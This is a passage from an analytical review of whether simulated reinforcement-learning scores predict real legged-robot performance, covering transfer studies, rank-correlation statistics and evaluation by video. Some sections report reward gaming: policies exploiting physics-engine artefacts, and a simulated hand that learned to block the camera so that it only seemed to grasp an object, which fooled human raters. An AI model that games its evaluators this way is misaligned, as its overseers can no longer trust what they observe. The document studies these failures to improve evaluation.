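In the harder of Dao and Fern's two robot experiments, the Go2 walked on its hind legs. The original policy hardly drifted in simulation. On the robot, each test lasted four seconds. The table shows how far the robot ended from its target position, combining the errors they measured along two axes.

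| Command | Original policy (m) | After correction (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, 0.5 m/s | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Backward, 0.5 m/s | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Sideways, positive direction, 0.5 m/s | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Sideways, negative direction, 0.5 m/s | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Turning, positive direction | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Turning, negative direction | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The correction helped with every command except one of the turns. Dao and Fern measured the positions by hand, to within about five centimetres, and reported one value per command, so the smaller changes may be noise. The original policy had already trained with randomised mass, friction and motor settings, but that evidently had not removed the drift.

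The type of correction also matters. Dao and Fern tested their method between two simulators. When the simulators differed only in friction and inertia, adjusting those properties worked well and the neural networks brought no benefit. When they put a spring on one joint of the target robot, adjusting friction and inertia made the policy much worse, and the networks helped. An engineer who doesn't know what the simulator lacks could easily choose the wrong correction.

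The method failed on the humanoid Digit. Under the original policy, the robot fell whenever it tried to walk backward, so the recordings contained no backward walking to learn from. The corrected simulator did not reproduce the falls, and policies trained further in it failed in the same way. Adding recordings of falls would not have solved the problem, because a robot can fall in many ways and the optimiser could match the data by making the simulated robot fall for an unrelated reason. The method can therefore improve a policy that already works to some extent on the robot, but it may not fix one that doesn't.

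### A change of shoes

A policy that works on a robot may stop working well after a small change to the robot. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put human shoes on a Go2 whose policy had been trained without them. When commanded to walk backward at 0.3 metres per second, the robot reached only about 0.1. After they froze the original network and trained small additional modules around it, the robot reached 0.25 metres per second.

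They tested the robot only at this setting, because shoes had caused the largest loss there in simulation. Across 24 simulated combinations of speed and direction, the unadapted policy kept 67% of its barefoot speed on average. By the definition of control competence used here, successful transfer to one body is limited evidence of competence on a slightly different one. It would still be unfair to call the barefoot policy incompetent, since people also walk differently in unfamiliar shoes.

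### When realism gets in the way of learning

More realism can also make training harder. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that an accurate simulator can make it too hard for a large humanoid to learn to walk. Learning algorithms usually explore by adding random changes to the requested joint positions. A light robot stutters at first and soon finds small, quick steps. A heavy one needs a stiffer PD controller to hold itself up, so the same random changes demand much larger torques.

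If every part of a robot is made c times as large, its mass and the maximum torque of its motors both grow as c³. The stiffness it needs is roughly proportional to mass times height, so it grows as c⁴. A robot twice as large therefore needs 16 times the stiffness but has only eight times the torque, so the same random change in position uses twice the share of the available torque. Exploration then keeps driving the motors to their limits, and the robot learns little that is useful.

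Morgenstein and colleagues trained Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo, in two stages. They first trained a policy in an idealised simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits, along with a network that predicts how the body will move next. A second policy then learned to imitate those predicted movements in a MuJoCo model carefully matched to the robot, and it ran on the robot without further training. They support their argument with only this case study, and they don't compare the method with ordinary training or report any measurements from the robot.

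If the argument is right, it supports the defenders of simple benchmarks, because a physically unrealistic task can still be useful for discovering a way of moving. But it doesn't justify treating the return from that task as evidence of real walking. The idealised policy never ran on Apollo, and the team needed a second round of training in an accurate simulator to produce a policy that could run on the robot.

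### Robot tasks and benchmark tasks

Real robots now walk with policies trained in simulation, but researchers built the training tasks for transfer, so this success doesn't prove that high simulated returns show control competence. The ANYmal task of Bjelonic and colleagues is simpler than most, yet it still differs from HalfCheetah in many of the respects that affected the robot trials.

| | HalfCheetah | ANYmal task |
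|---|---|---|
| Goal | Run as fast as possible | Match a requested speed and turning rate |
| Penalties | Large commands | Energy use, collisions, hard footfalls |
| Commands | Joint torques | Joint positions |
| Motors | No delay | Fitted friction, inertia and delay |
| Sensors | Exact | Noisy |
| Surroundings | Flat floor, no pushes | Pushes, varied friction, stairs and slopes |

The choice of reward may matter as much as the physics. In HalfCheetah, an engine artefact that adds one metre per second adds 1,000 to the return. The ANYmal reward for speed has the form exp(−error²/σ), where σ is a constant, so it is highest at the requested speed. A policy therefore gains nothing by exploiting the engine to go faster than requested, though it could still exploit it to save energy.

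Researchers also revise such rewards after watching the robot. Bjelonic and colleagues describe this as common practice but criticise it because people often repeat it many times without much system. They needed only four reward terms, while many other controllers use more than ten. Still, the practice gives the final reward some connection to the real world, because researchers change the reward if a policy earns a high return but shakes the robot. HalfCheetah has no physical counterpart, so its reward has never been corrected this way.

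*DrEureka*, by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues (2024), compares rewards that a large language model wrote for a walking quadruped with and without instructions to keep the behaviour safe. The policy trained on the reward written without those instructions moved fast in simulation but did not work properly on the robot. Its simulated speed was a poor guide to its performance on the robot for much the same reason that a HalfCheetah return would be.

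Successful transfer is evidence against the strongest version of Recht's suspicion, that policies trained in these engines mostly learn to exploit bad contact physics. If they did, accurate motor models would not be enough to make them walk on real floors. Apollo's final policy was trained in MuJoCo, the engine Recht had in mind. These successes support using simulation to train walking robots, but they don't show whether a policy with a return of 10,000 on HalfCheetah is fast because it runs well or because it exploits an artefact.

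### Failures that nobody counts

The published trials probably make transfer look more reliable than it is. When a robot falls over, the team usually changes the simulator or the reward and tries again, and the paper describes the version that worked. Dao and Fern's section on Digit is an exception, but they don't say how many times the robot fell.

Selective reporting can make transfer to real robots look more reliable than it is. Suppose 40 teams each try three policies on a robot, and each policy independently has a 50% chance of working. A team has at least one success with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so about 35 teams can report a policy that transferred. If the other five publish nothing, every paper reports a success even though about half of the policies failed.

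A few well-documented successes are enough to establish that transfer is possible, but the bias matters a great deal when estimating how likely the next high-scoring policy is to work. That estimate requires running a set of policies on the same robot, including those with mediocre simulated scores, and reporting every result.

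## Whether simulated scores predict the ranking of policies on hardware

A few groups have run a whole set of policies on the same robot and compared their order there with their order in simulation.

### Rank correlation with five policies

Suppose five policies have the simulated returns below and cover these distances on a robot in one minute. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Simulated return | Distance on robot (m) | Simulated rank | Real rank | Difference d |
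|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,200 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 5,100 | 41 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4,900 | 38 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4,000 | 35 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 2,500 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For n policies without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here the squared differences in rank add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. The simulated scores put seven of the ten pairs in the right order, but anyone who picks policy A loses 11 metres compared with B.

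Rank correlation treats every swap alike, whether the two policies are nearly equal or far apart. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends using it alongside *mean maximum rank violation*, which weights each swap by the real difference. This measure takes, for each policy, the largest real gap to any policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps across all policies. Here the gaps are 11, 11, 8, 5 and 0 metres, which average 7 metres. Many studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the scores themselves lie to a straight line.

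Five policies can be ranked in 120 orders, so if the simulator has no predictive value, the simulated ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the hardware ranking exactly. A correlation of 0.4 or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, compared how nine learned navigation policies ranked in simulation and on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. They scanned a laboratory containing cardboard obstacles, loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator, and ran each policy 45 times in simulation and 45 times on the robot, along the same routes. The real runs took about 40 hours.

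The measures were the success rate and a path score that gives a successful run more credit for a shorter path. The original settings were close to those of a public competition held in Habitat in 2019.

| Comparison of simulator and robot | Original settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Pearson correlation, path score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
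| Pairs in the wrong order, path score | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The adjustment that mattered changed how the simulator handled collisions. Originally, a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies learned to use this to cut corners. The path score counted only the straight line between the start and end of a slide, so a path could appear to go through the wall. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something. One policy had a path score of 0.80 in the original simulator and 0.58 on the robot. Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off, and a later navigation study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), did so for the same reason.

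This is a clear case of simulator exploitation, with a known cause and a measured effect on the comparison between policies. But the original simulator was a better guide than the 0.18 suggests. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in it, so their success rates barely distinguished them. For the path score, the rank correlations calculated from the published values are about 0.70 before the change and 0.90 after it. The best policy on the robot also came first in the original simulator, though only by 0.01.

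The adjusted figures are probably somewhat too high, because the group tested 11 levels of motor noise, each with sliding on and off, and kept the combination that gave the highest correlation for these nine policies. The best noise level was zero even though real motors are noisy, which suggests that the noise model was wrong. The sliding fix is easier to trust because there is a physical reason for it. There is no equally easy fix for legged robots, since a simulator has to let feet touch the floor.

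### Thirteen checkpoints of a humanoid

Khor and Weng compared policies' simulated scores with their performance on a legged robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. They took late checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) from two training runs in Isaac Gym. On the real robot, they tested thirteen checkpoints on stepping in place and another five on walking over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees.

The hardware score rewarded an upright torso and staying up, and penalised torso rotation, fast joint movement, extreme joint angles and large hip angles. The five checkpoints on rough ground also received a stability score based only on the two torso terms. The table shows how well several simulated measures predicted the ranking on the robot.

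| Simulated measure | 13 checkpoints, full score | 5 checkpoints, full score | 5 checkpoints, stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward, Isaac Gym | negative | – | – |
| New test in MuJoCo | below 0.25 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| MuJoCo with a learned attacker | below 0.25 | – | – |
| Worst-case estimate, best setting | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Choosing among the 13 policies by training reward would have worked no better than choosing at random, and possibly worse. This is the most direct evidence so far against choosing a legged robot's policy by its simulated return. However, the two rankings disagree partly because they are based on somewhat different scores. The training reward included the position and speed of the pelvis, which the hardware score left out because the robot cannot measure them accurately. The MuJoCo test is the fairer comparison because it used the same score as the robot.

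The samples are also too small for firm conclusions in either direction. With 13 policies, an observed correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.7, and one of 0.55 has an interval from about 0 to 0.85. The data are compatible with a useless simulator and with a fairly good one. With five policies, a third of random orders give a correlation of −0.3 or lower, so that result is very weak evidence. The perfect match on rough ground is unlikely to be luck, so that test, taken alone, favours the simulator.

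Khor and Weng attribute the simulated runs' match with the robot on the full score, but not on the other, to the full score's balance of stability, efficiency and posture. Another reason may be that joint speeds and hip angles depend largely on movement patterns that the policy keeps on the robot, while torso motion depends more on the contact between the feet and the ground.

For wheeled vehicles too, whether a simulator ranks controllers correctly depends on the measure as much as on the simulator. In *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026), the simulated and hardware rankings were similar for steering accuracy and smoothness, with rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.94. The rankings did not match for a measure of efficiency (−0.71) or for how close the vehicle stopped to its goal (0.03). Both of these measures depend on speed, and the simulated vehicle drove at exactly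 the requested speed while the real one did not.

### The worst-case estimate

The estimate in the table's last row comes from Khor and Weng's own method. They suppose that the robot will visit good and bad states in somewhat different proportions from the simulated one, and they compute the lowest average reward this could produce. Let q(s) be the share of time the simulated robot spends in state s, and ψ(s) the reward there. The method looks for new shares w(s) that minimise

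Σ ψ(s)w(s), subject to Σ w(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k.

The shares must add up to 1, none may be negative, and k limits how far they can move from the simulated ones. The problem has a simple solution as long as no share would have to go below zero:

worst case = average reward − √k × standard deviation of the reward.

The method thus penalises policies whose reward varies a lot from moment to moment. That seems sensible, since a humanoid that sways in simulation may be close to falling on a real floor.

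Khor and Weng also state a theorem that, for every k, the worst-case estimate ranks policies at least as reliably as the plain average does. Their proof relies first on the claim that moving weight towards bad states reduces the variance of the reward, but it can also increase it. For example, a policy that earns 1 in 90% of states and 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the weight shifts until the policy earns 1 only half the time, the variance rises to 0.25. This shift uses 1.78 of the allowance k, so it is permitted at k = 2.5, the setting that gave the correlation of 0.55.

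The next step bounds the error of each estimate by a multiple of the standard deviation and treats the estimate with the smaller bound as more accurate, but a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

The theorem's conclusion also has a direct counterexample. Suppose the simulator is perfect, one policy always earns 0.8, and the policy just described averages 0.9. The plain average ranks them correctly. At k = 2.5, the worst-case estimate is 0.43 for the second policy and still 0.8 for the first, which reverses the correct ranking. The theorem is therefore false as stated, and the method has to be judged by its results.

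Those results are promising but come from varying k and comparing each outcome with the known hardware order. An engineer with a new robot doesn't have that order, so they cannot tell which k to use. On the stability score, a k of 6 raised the correlation from −0.3 to 0.9 when the simulation included disturbances and to 0.3 when it did not. A fairer test would choose k using the 13 checkpoints and apply the same value to other policies.

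### How much the policies differ

Checkpoints taken after the reward levels off differ little, which lowers the correlation, as it did among the good walkers in the 100-policy example. Their order on hardware also becomes unreliable. In the stability test on rough ground, Khor and Weng measured each policy's average to within about 3%, so any two policies closer than that may be ranked in the wrong order by chance.

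Studies with more varied policies report much better agreement between simulation and hardware, mostly for robot arms. Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, found Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, one of which was putting a block into a bowl, and simulation ranked every pair of policies correctly. They had added a third type of policy to widen the range of performance. But with only three policies per task, a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

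Pooling several tasks can also raise a correlation. *H2RBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.85 over four methods on four tasks each. If every method does well on one task and poorly on another, both in simulation and on the robot, the pooled scores will correlate even if the simulated scores do not distinguish the methods. The correlation within each task is the relevant one for choosing a method.

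Simulated and real scores can still rank checkpoints from a single training run similarly if the checkpoints differ enough in quality. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), one policy for packing a toy succeeded most often after 5,000 training steps and was much worse by 7,000, both in simulation and on the real arm. The simulator also mattered, as a baseline built in Isaac Lab had a correlation of only 0.237 on a rope task in the same study.

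The best counterexample to general pessimism about simulated rankings comes from a powered leg prosthesis. *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (2026) tested 25 controllers on each of three people and found Pearson correlations above 0.96 between simulated and measured returns. The controller that did best on the hardware was always among the simulation's top five. The simulation takes part of the motion from recordings, so it has less to predict than one that must compute the motion of an entire walking body. Still, the study shows that testing 25 controllers on hardware is practical and that a simulator tailored to one device can rank them well.

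### RoboGauge

Some researchers try to build a simulated score that predicts hardware performance better than the training reward does. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboGauge, which takes policies trained in Isaac Gym for the Unitree Go2 quadruped and tests them in MuJoCo. The tests cover seven kinds of terrain, such as slopes and stairs both up and down, at nine levels of friction.

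For each combination, a search finds the hardest terrain level L, from 1 to 10, at which the robot reaches its goal in more than 80% of attempts. The program then computes eight measures at that level, including speed errors, motor power, tilt and smoothness of the torques, each scaled so that 1 is best. It combines them in a weighted geometric mean,

Q = (Π mᵢ^wᵢ)^(1/Σwᵢ),

where the measures of task completion have weight 2 and the rest have weight 1. One measure near zero pulls the whole product down, so a policy cannot make up for violent torques by tracking speed well. The score for the combination is

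S = 0.09(L − 1) + 0.19Q,

and the final score is the average over all terrains and frictions. A policy that passes level 5 with a quality of 0.9 gets 0.531, slightly more than one that scrapes through level 6 with a quality of 0.4, which gets 0.526. A HalfCheetah return has no counterpart to Q apart from its weak effort penalty.

Wu and colleagues recorded a real Go2 with motion-capture cameras to check six of the eight measures against the values from each simulator. The table gives the average absolute errors.

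| Measure | RoboGauge (MuJoCo) | Training engine (Isaac Gym) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, overall | 0.056 | 0.088 |
| Tracking, forward and sideways speed | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| Tracking, turning speed | 0.024 | 0.155 |
| Safety (power and joint limits) | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Quality (tilt and smoothness) | 0.012 | 0.038 |

RoboGauge is more accurate than the training engine overall, but its advantage in tracking comes entirely from turning. For forward and sideways speed, its error is four times the training engine's. That error may not affect how policies rank, because RoboGauge underestimated the robot's performance by a nearly constant 0.08 to 0.10 in all four test conditions.

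A more serious weakness of the comparison is that it used only one policy, which Wu and colleagues picked because it did well in training and badly on the robot. The training engine was bound to look inaccurate for such a policy, just as a simulator would look good for a policy picked because it had transferred well. Errors on one policy, however small, also cannot show that a score ranks several policies correctly.

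Their robot trials allow a rough check of the ranking. Besides their own controller, they tested three others trained with published methods (CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ) and the one Unitree supplies with the robot.

| Controller | RoboGauge score | Sideways pulls survived (of 20) | Slippery stairs (of 85) | 30 cm obstacle (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' | 0.671 | 18 | 85 | 17 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11 | 18 | 0 |
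| HIM | 0.538 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Unitree's | – | 5 | 85 | 0 |

For the four controllers with a score, the rank correlation is 1 on the pulls and 0.8 on the stairs. This is encouraging, but most of the agreement comes from the winner. The other three perform so similarly on the pulls that 20 attempts aren't enough to rank them. Wu and colleagues built the winner and refined its training using RoboGauge scores. This could count in the suite's favour, since improving the score went along with a robot that works. But the same people made the score and the controller and ran the test, so someone else would have to repeat it with controllers that nobody had tuned for RoboGauge.

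Unitree's controller came last on the pulls and tied for first on the stairs, so the hardware tests give no single ranking of policies for a simulator to predict.

### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulated runs can also help measure one policy's performance on the robot more precisely. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sim2Val* with a statistical technique called control variates. They tested a quadruped with 200 random speed commands for two seconds each, measured how far its speed was from the command, and then simulated the same 200 commands and 400 more.

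Suppose the 200 commands happened to be harder than usual. The simulator would show this, because the average simulated error on them would be higher than on the other 400, and one could lower the real estimate to compensate. Write F for the average real error, G for the average simulated error on the same commands and G′ for the average on the extra ones. The corrected estimate is

F − β(G − G′).

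If F is 0.48, G is 0.32, G′ is 0.30 and β is 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.47. The best β depends on the correlation r between real and simulated errors across commands. With n paired trials and k extra ones, the variance of the estimate shrinks by the factor

1 − r² · k/(k + n).

Bias in the simulator does not bias the estimate, because it appears in both G and G′ and cancels. A bad simulator neither improves the estimate nor makes it worse.

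In this case it hardly helped, because the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. At a correlation of 0.9, the same numbers of trials would have cut the variance by 54%. Luo and colleagues then set aside 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 and cut the variance by 6%. They calculate that 145 paired trials would now give the same precision as 200, but this excludes the 50 used to train the model, so the real saving is about five trials. For self-driving cars, where their simulator reconstructed recorded scenes and the correlation exceeded 0.9, the variance fell by up to 83%.

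The correlation of 0.07 means that this simulator barely predicted which commands the real robot would follow badly. It concerns one policy under different commands, so it does not measure how well the simulator ranks policies.

Direct measurement took only 200 trials, which add up to less than seven minutes of walking. The average error was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.0045, which is precise enough to distinguish this policy from one with an average error of 0.50.

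### The size of a decisive study

The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for an observed rank correlation of 0.6, to help estimate how many policies would be needed to settle whether simulated scores predict the hardware ranking for a legged robot.

| Policies tested | Confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 13 | 0.05 to 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.30 to 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.38 to 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.45 to 0.72 |

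About 50 policies would be enough to tell a useful simulator from a nearly useless one. They should come from separate training runs and several algorithms, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run share most of their weights and so give less information than the same number of separately trained policies. Mouret and colleagues tested thousands of gaits on a real quadruped, but those gaits differed in only two parameters.

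The policies should also cover a known range of walking ability. A sample ranging from policies that fall often to the best walkers would show whether simulated scores can identify bad policies. A second sample of about 50, all from the top of the range, would show whether the scores can rank good ones, which is harder. A single correlation over both samples would obscure how well the scores rank the good policies.

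Each policy needs enough trials to keep measurement noise from obscuring the true ranking. If the standard error is a third of the spread between policies, noise lowers the correlation between simulated and hardware scores by only about 5%. If it equals the spread, the correlation falls by about 30%. In the quadruped data, single trials varied by about 0.064. For policies that walk well and whose average errors have a spread of 0.02, keeping the standard error to a third of the spread would take about 90 trials per policy. Testing 50 such policies would take two and a half hours of walking in total, plus much more time for resets and repairs.

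Two recent studies used safeguards worth copying. In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), the person who tested four robot-arm checkpoints on hardware had not seen their simulated results and so could not favour the expected winner. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) ran the final checkpoints of three seeds per method on the ANYmal quadruped, without using the robot to select the best checkpoints. Studies should also set any adjustable quantity, such as Khor and Weng's k or Habitat's noise level, using half of the policies and test it on the other half.

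Even a study of this size would not directly validate HalfCheetah scores, because no HalfCheetah robot exists. The closest substitute would be to train policies for a Go2 or a G1 with a benchmark-style reward (distance minus a small effort penalty) and then measure how far each policy travels on a real floor.

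## Watching videos of the learned behaviour

A person who watches a policy for ten seconds can notice faults that do not affect its return, including faults nobody thought to test for. But some aspects of a policy's behaviour show up in neither the video nor the return.

### What viewers have found

The best-known example is a HalfCheetah that moves along on its back, which the environment's reward does not penalize. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) includes a video of it from a run of the Normalized Advantage Function algorithm. Irpan guesses that the policy first learned to fall forward, which earned more than standing still, and then to add a burst of force that turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it was flipping reliably, it kept landing on its back, and pushing itself along from there was probably easier to learn than getting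 up and running.

Irpan points out that we can call this silly only because we see the body from outside and know that running on one's feet works better. The policy's 17 inputs include the body's tilt, so a line of code could detect an upside-down cheetah. But someone would have to think to write that line, whereas a viewer notices without being told what to look for.

The example is weaker evidence against high scores than it looks, because Irpan gives no return for the run and presents it as a case of training that got stuck. The same caution applies to the odd gaits that Mania and colleagues found when they trained Humanoids with 100 seeds. Some Humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirl. These gaits came from seeds on which training was slow, and Mania and colleagues do not report a return for each gait.

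Two of the cases already described come with a reported return, about 5,000 for the motionless Humanoid and about 130 for the Swimmer that curls up and flails. Henderson and colleagues confirmed the flailing in video replays and warn that a learning curve can look like success when the policy has not learned to swim. They ask researchers to show the learned policy in action as well as report its returns.

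In all these cases, the return is unremarkable or unknown. The evidence from watching the highest-scoring policies is mostly opinion. Recht, for example, thinks the 2012 planner walked better than learned policies, and Irpan thinks its movements compare well with those of policies that a 2017 project trained for 6,400 processor hours.

### Videos on leaderboards and in papers

When Brockman and colleagues launched Gym in 2016, they had no hidden test set that could reveal overfitting, so they hoped users would review each other's work. They asked for a write-up that described the algorithm and its parameters and linked to the code. They also made it easy to provide a video, though they did not ask for one in the same way. Gym's monitoring tool ran by default, could film occasional episodes, and produced files that users could post on the website. The example script in rllab's *Integrating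 with OpenAI Gym* also filmed periodically, then printed instructions for uploading the results. OpenAI stopped accepting uploads at the end of August 2017, according to a programming book from Packt.

OpenAI Gym's *Leaderboard*, a wiki page that anyone could edit, replaced the scoreboards. It calls links to videos "optional, but encouraged". Seven of its eight Walker2d entries link to a video or animation, but only one of its four Ant entries does. One of those seven Walker2d entries scored 5,594.75, apparently the TRPO result that Rajeswaran and colleagues compared with their linear policies, so anyone who doubted the comparison could have watched the network walk.

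For the Humanoid, the wiki sets no reward threshold and defines solving the task as "acquiring human like motions", which people would normally judge by watching. The only entry reports a return of 12,600 for episodes of up to 2,000 steps. If the usual bonus of 5 per step applied, a Humanoid could earn 10,000 by standing still. Under the reward settings used earlier, the other 2,600 would mean it moved forward at about one metre per second. It could reach that speed by walking normally or by hopping on one leg, and only the entry's video can show which it did.

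Papers customarily link to videos, as Henderson and colleagues do for their Swimmer replays. Filming is also optional in current software. Isaac Lab's *Recording video clips during training* describes a setting that users switch on, choosing the length of the clips and the interval between them. *Recording Agents*, a guide to Gym's successor, Gymnasium, recommends filming every episode and using several seeds when testing a trained policy.

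During training, Gymnasium's default schedule records episodes 0, 1, 8, 27 and so on up to 729, then every thousandth. Random search needed 142,600 episodes for the Humanoid, and a run of that length would produce about 150 videos. The author then decides which ones readers see. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models, describes a leaderboard that runs the submitted policies itself in 87 environments, so the author doesn't choose the video. But the leaderboard displays only the best model's run, so visitors don't see a typical submission.

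### What a video leaves out

Video is good for judging posture, falls, dragging feet and contacts that look physically wrong, such as a leg that passes through the floor or a jump much higher than the push-off could produce. The static poses that DIAYN learned on DeepMind's Hopper were obvious even in still pictures.

Motor commands are much harder to see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained policies from human judgements instead of a reward formula. Gym's tasks penalise large torques, but the paper removed that penalty because people cannot see torques on video. A policy that switches between full force forwards and backwards may look smooth on video, because a heavy body averages out the changes.

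Contact with the ground is also hard to check. HalfCheetah runs five physics steps per command, so a video with one frame per command skips four of every five computed positions, and a foot can touch the floor and leave it between two frames. ManiSkill, a simulation suite for robot manipulation, has a recording option that also renders the intermediate steps. Even with those steps rendered, small errors are invisible at normal size. If one pixel covers five millimetres of the simulated world, a foot that sinks half a millimetre into the floor moves a tenth of a pixel. The foot-tapping exploit described earlier could look like ordinary running.

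A video also shows only some of a policy's episodes, so it can miss occasional failures. If a policy falls in 5% of its episodes, ten randomly chosen episodes will include no fall about 60% of the time. A viewer would need to watch 59 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. A hand-picked clip is even weaker evidence, because a policy that falls in half of its episodes will almost certainly have a good one among ten.

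### The hand that only seemed to grasp

A video can also mislead a viewer about something in full view. In Christiano and colleagues' method, a person watches two short clips and chooses the better one, and a second network learns to predict these choices. The policy then learns to maximise the predicted approval. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

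This policy had been trained on the viewers' approval, so their mistakes raised its reward, just as artefacts of the physics engine can raise a HalfCheetah policy's reward. Ordinary benchmark policies are not trained on approval, so they would fool a viewer only by accident. The risk returns when researchers watch videos, adjust the reward and retrain until the motion looks right, because they are then selecting for appearance. A second camera angle would probably have exposed the false grasp, and one is easy to add in a simulator.

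### Odd gaits and natural ones

Viewers who can see the motion clearly still have to judge whether it is good. No animal has HalfCheetah's body, and nobody knows what its best gait looks like. Christiano and colleagues deliberately trained a HalfCheetah to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Someone who saw that clip without knowing the goal would probably call it a failure. The one-legged Humanoid gait that Mania and colleagues describe may look much the same, but nobody intended it.

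A natural gait can also be fragile. The walker that Rajeswaran and colleagues tested walked very well until a small disturbance made it fall. A video of it walking undisturbed would not have shown this weakness.

Studies of generated motion give other reasons to distrust how a motion looks. In *ECHO-G* (2026), 45 people rated videos of a Unitree G1 humanoid gesturing as it spoke, without knowing which method had produced each one. On a five-point scale for human-likeness, the paper's own method scored 3.45, while motion transferred from human recordings scored 2.67. The human source therefore did not guarantee a higher score, perhaps because transferring the motion to a robot's body had spoiled it. The videos were also kinematic renderings, which draw the robot in each pose without simulating forces, so the ratings could not show whether a G1 would stay upright while making the gestures.

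*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) tested separately whether generated robot videos looked real and whether a robot could carry out the motions they showed. In the first test, thirteen people tried to tell the generated videos from real ones. In the second, a program trained on real robot data inferred the commands for the motions from the videos. Two generators trained with real robot data did significantly better than others on the second test, but succeeded only 40.74% and 18.52% of the time.

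The wording of the question put to raters matters too. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024), on animated gestures, notes that researchers use "quality", "naturalness", "realism" and "lifelikeness" interchangeably, even in their instructions to raters. For *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?* (2023), people rated animated figures on how natural they looked and how well they matched a written description. The two ratings appear to have correlated at 0.63, so people did not treat looking natural and matching the description as the same thing.

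Experiments by Christiano and colleagues support the view that return tracks something viewers recognise as progress. Contractors read one or two sentences about each of eight simulated robot tasks and then compared clips of about 1.5 seconds. Training on 700 of their answers per task nearly matched training on the true reward, so people who know the goal must mostly prefer the clips that earn more reward. On Ant, human answers worked significantly better than answers computed from the reward, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer an upright robot. But 1.5 seconds is only 3% of a HalfCheetah episode, too short to show whether a gait lasts.

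### Language models as judges

Because human raters are slow, some researchers now use vision-language models, which take both images and text, to rate motion. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) compared one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people who rated 20 groups of anonymised videos of four-legged robots. The model and the people ranked three video generators in the same order for naturalness and for two other qualities. With only three generators, a random order would match one time in six on any one quality. The second and third generators were also refinements of the first, so their order was easy to guess.

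*Open-UniMo* (2026) reports strong agreement between the judge's ranking of the models and that of five volunteers, who compared outputs on 100 random examples for each task and quality. A judge can rank models correctly and still be unreliable on a single clip. Suppose one model's output is better in every pair, but the judge picks it only 60% of the time. Over 100 pairs, the judge will still pick the better model more often than the other with a probability of about 97%.

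The judges would have to notice an engine artefact in a single clip, where they have two weaknesses. *TEXEDO* (2026) gives its judges 8 or 16 evenly spaced frames of each humanoid motion. In a 50-second HalfCheetah episode, 16 frames would be about three seconds apart, with many strides between them. *NextMotionQA* (2026) reports that current models are weakest at working out which body part moved at which moment, which a judge must do to spot a foot that slips on landing. Nobody appears to have tested these judges, or measured agreement among human viewers, on policies trained for the MuJoCo benchmarks.

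### A viewing protocol

A group that wants its videos to count as evidence could do the following:

1. Train at least ten seeds and film the policies with the best, median and worst returns.
2. Draw ten episode numbers at random for each policy before looking at any footage, and show those episodes uncut.
3. Film from two angles over a patterned floor, so that sliding feet are visible.
4. Render every physics step around each landing, play it in slow motion and draw the contact force on each foot as an arrow. Friction from a real, stationary floor opposes sliding, so an arrow that pushes a sliding foot further along is suspicious.
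5. Hide the method and the return from the raters, shuffle the clips, and ask separately about falls, sliding and whether the body does what the task intends. Where an overall judgement is needed, show clips in pairs, because Christiano and colleagues found that people compare more consistently than they score.
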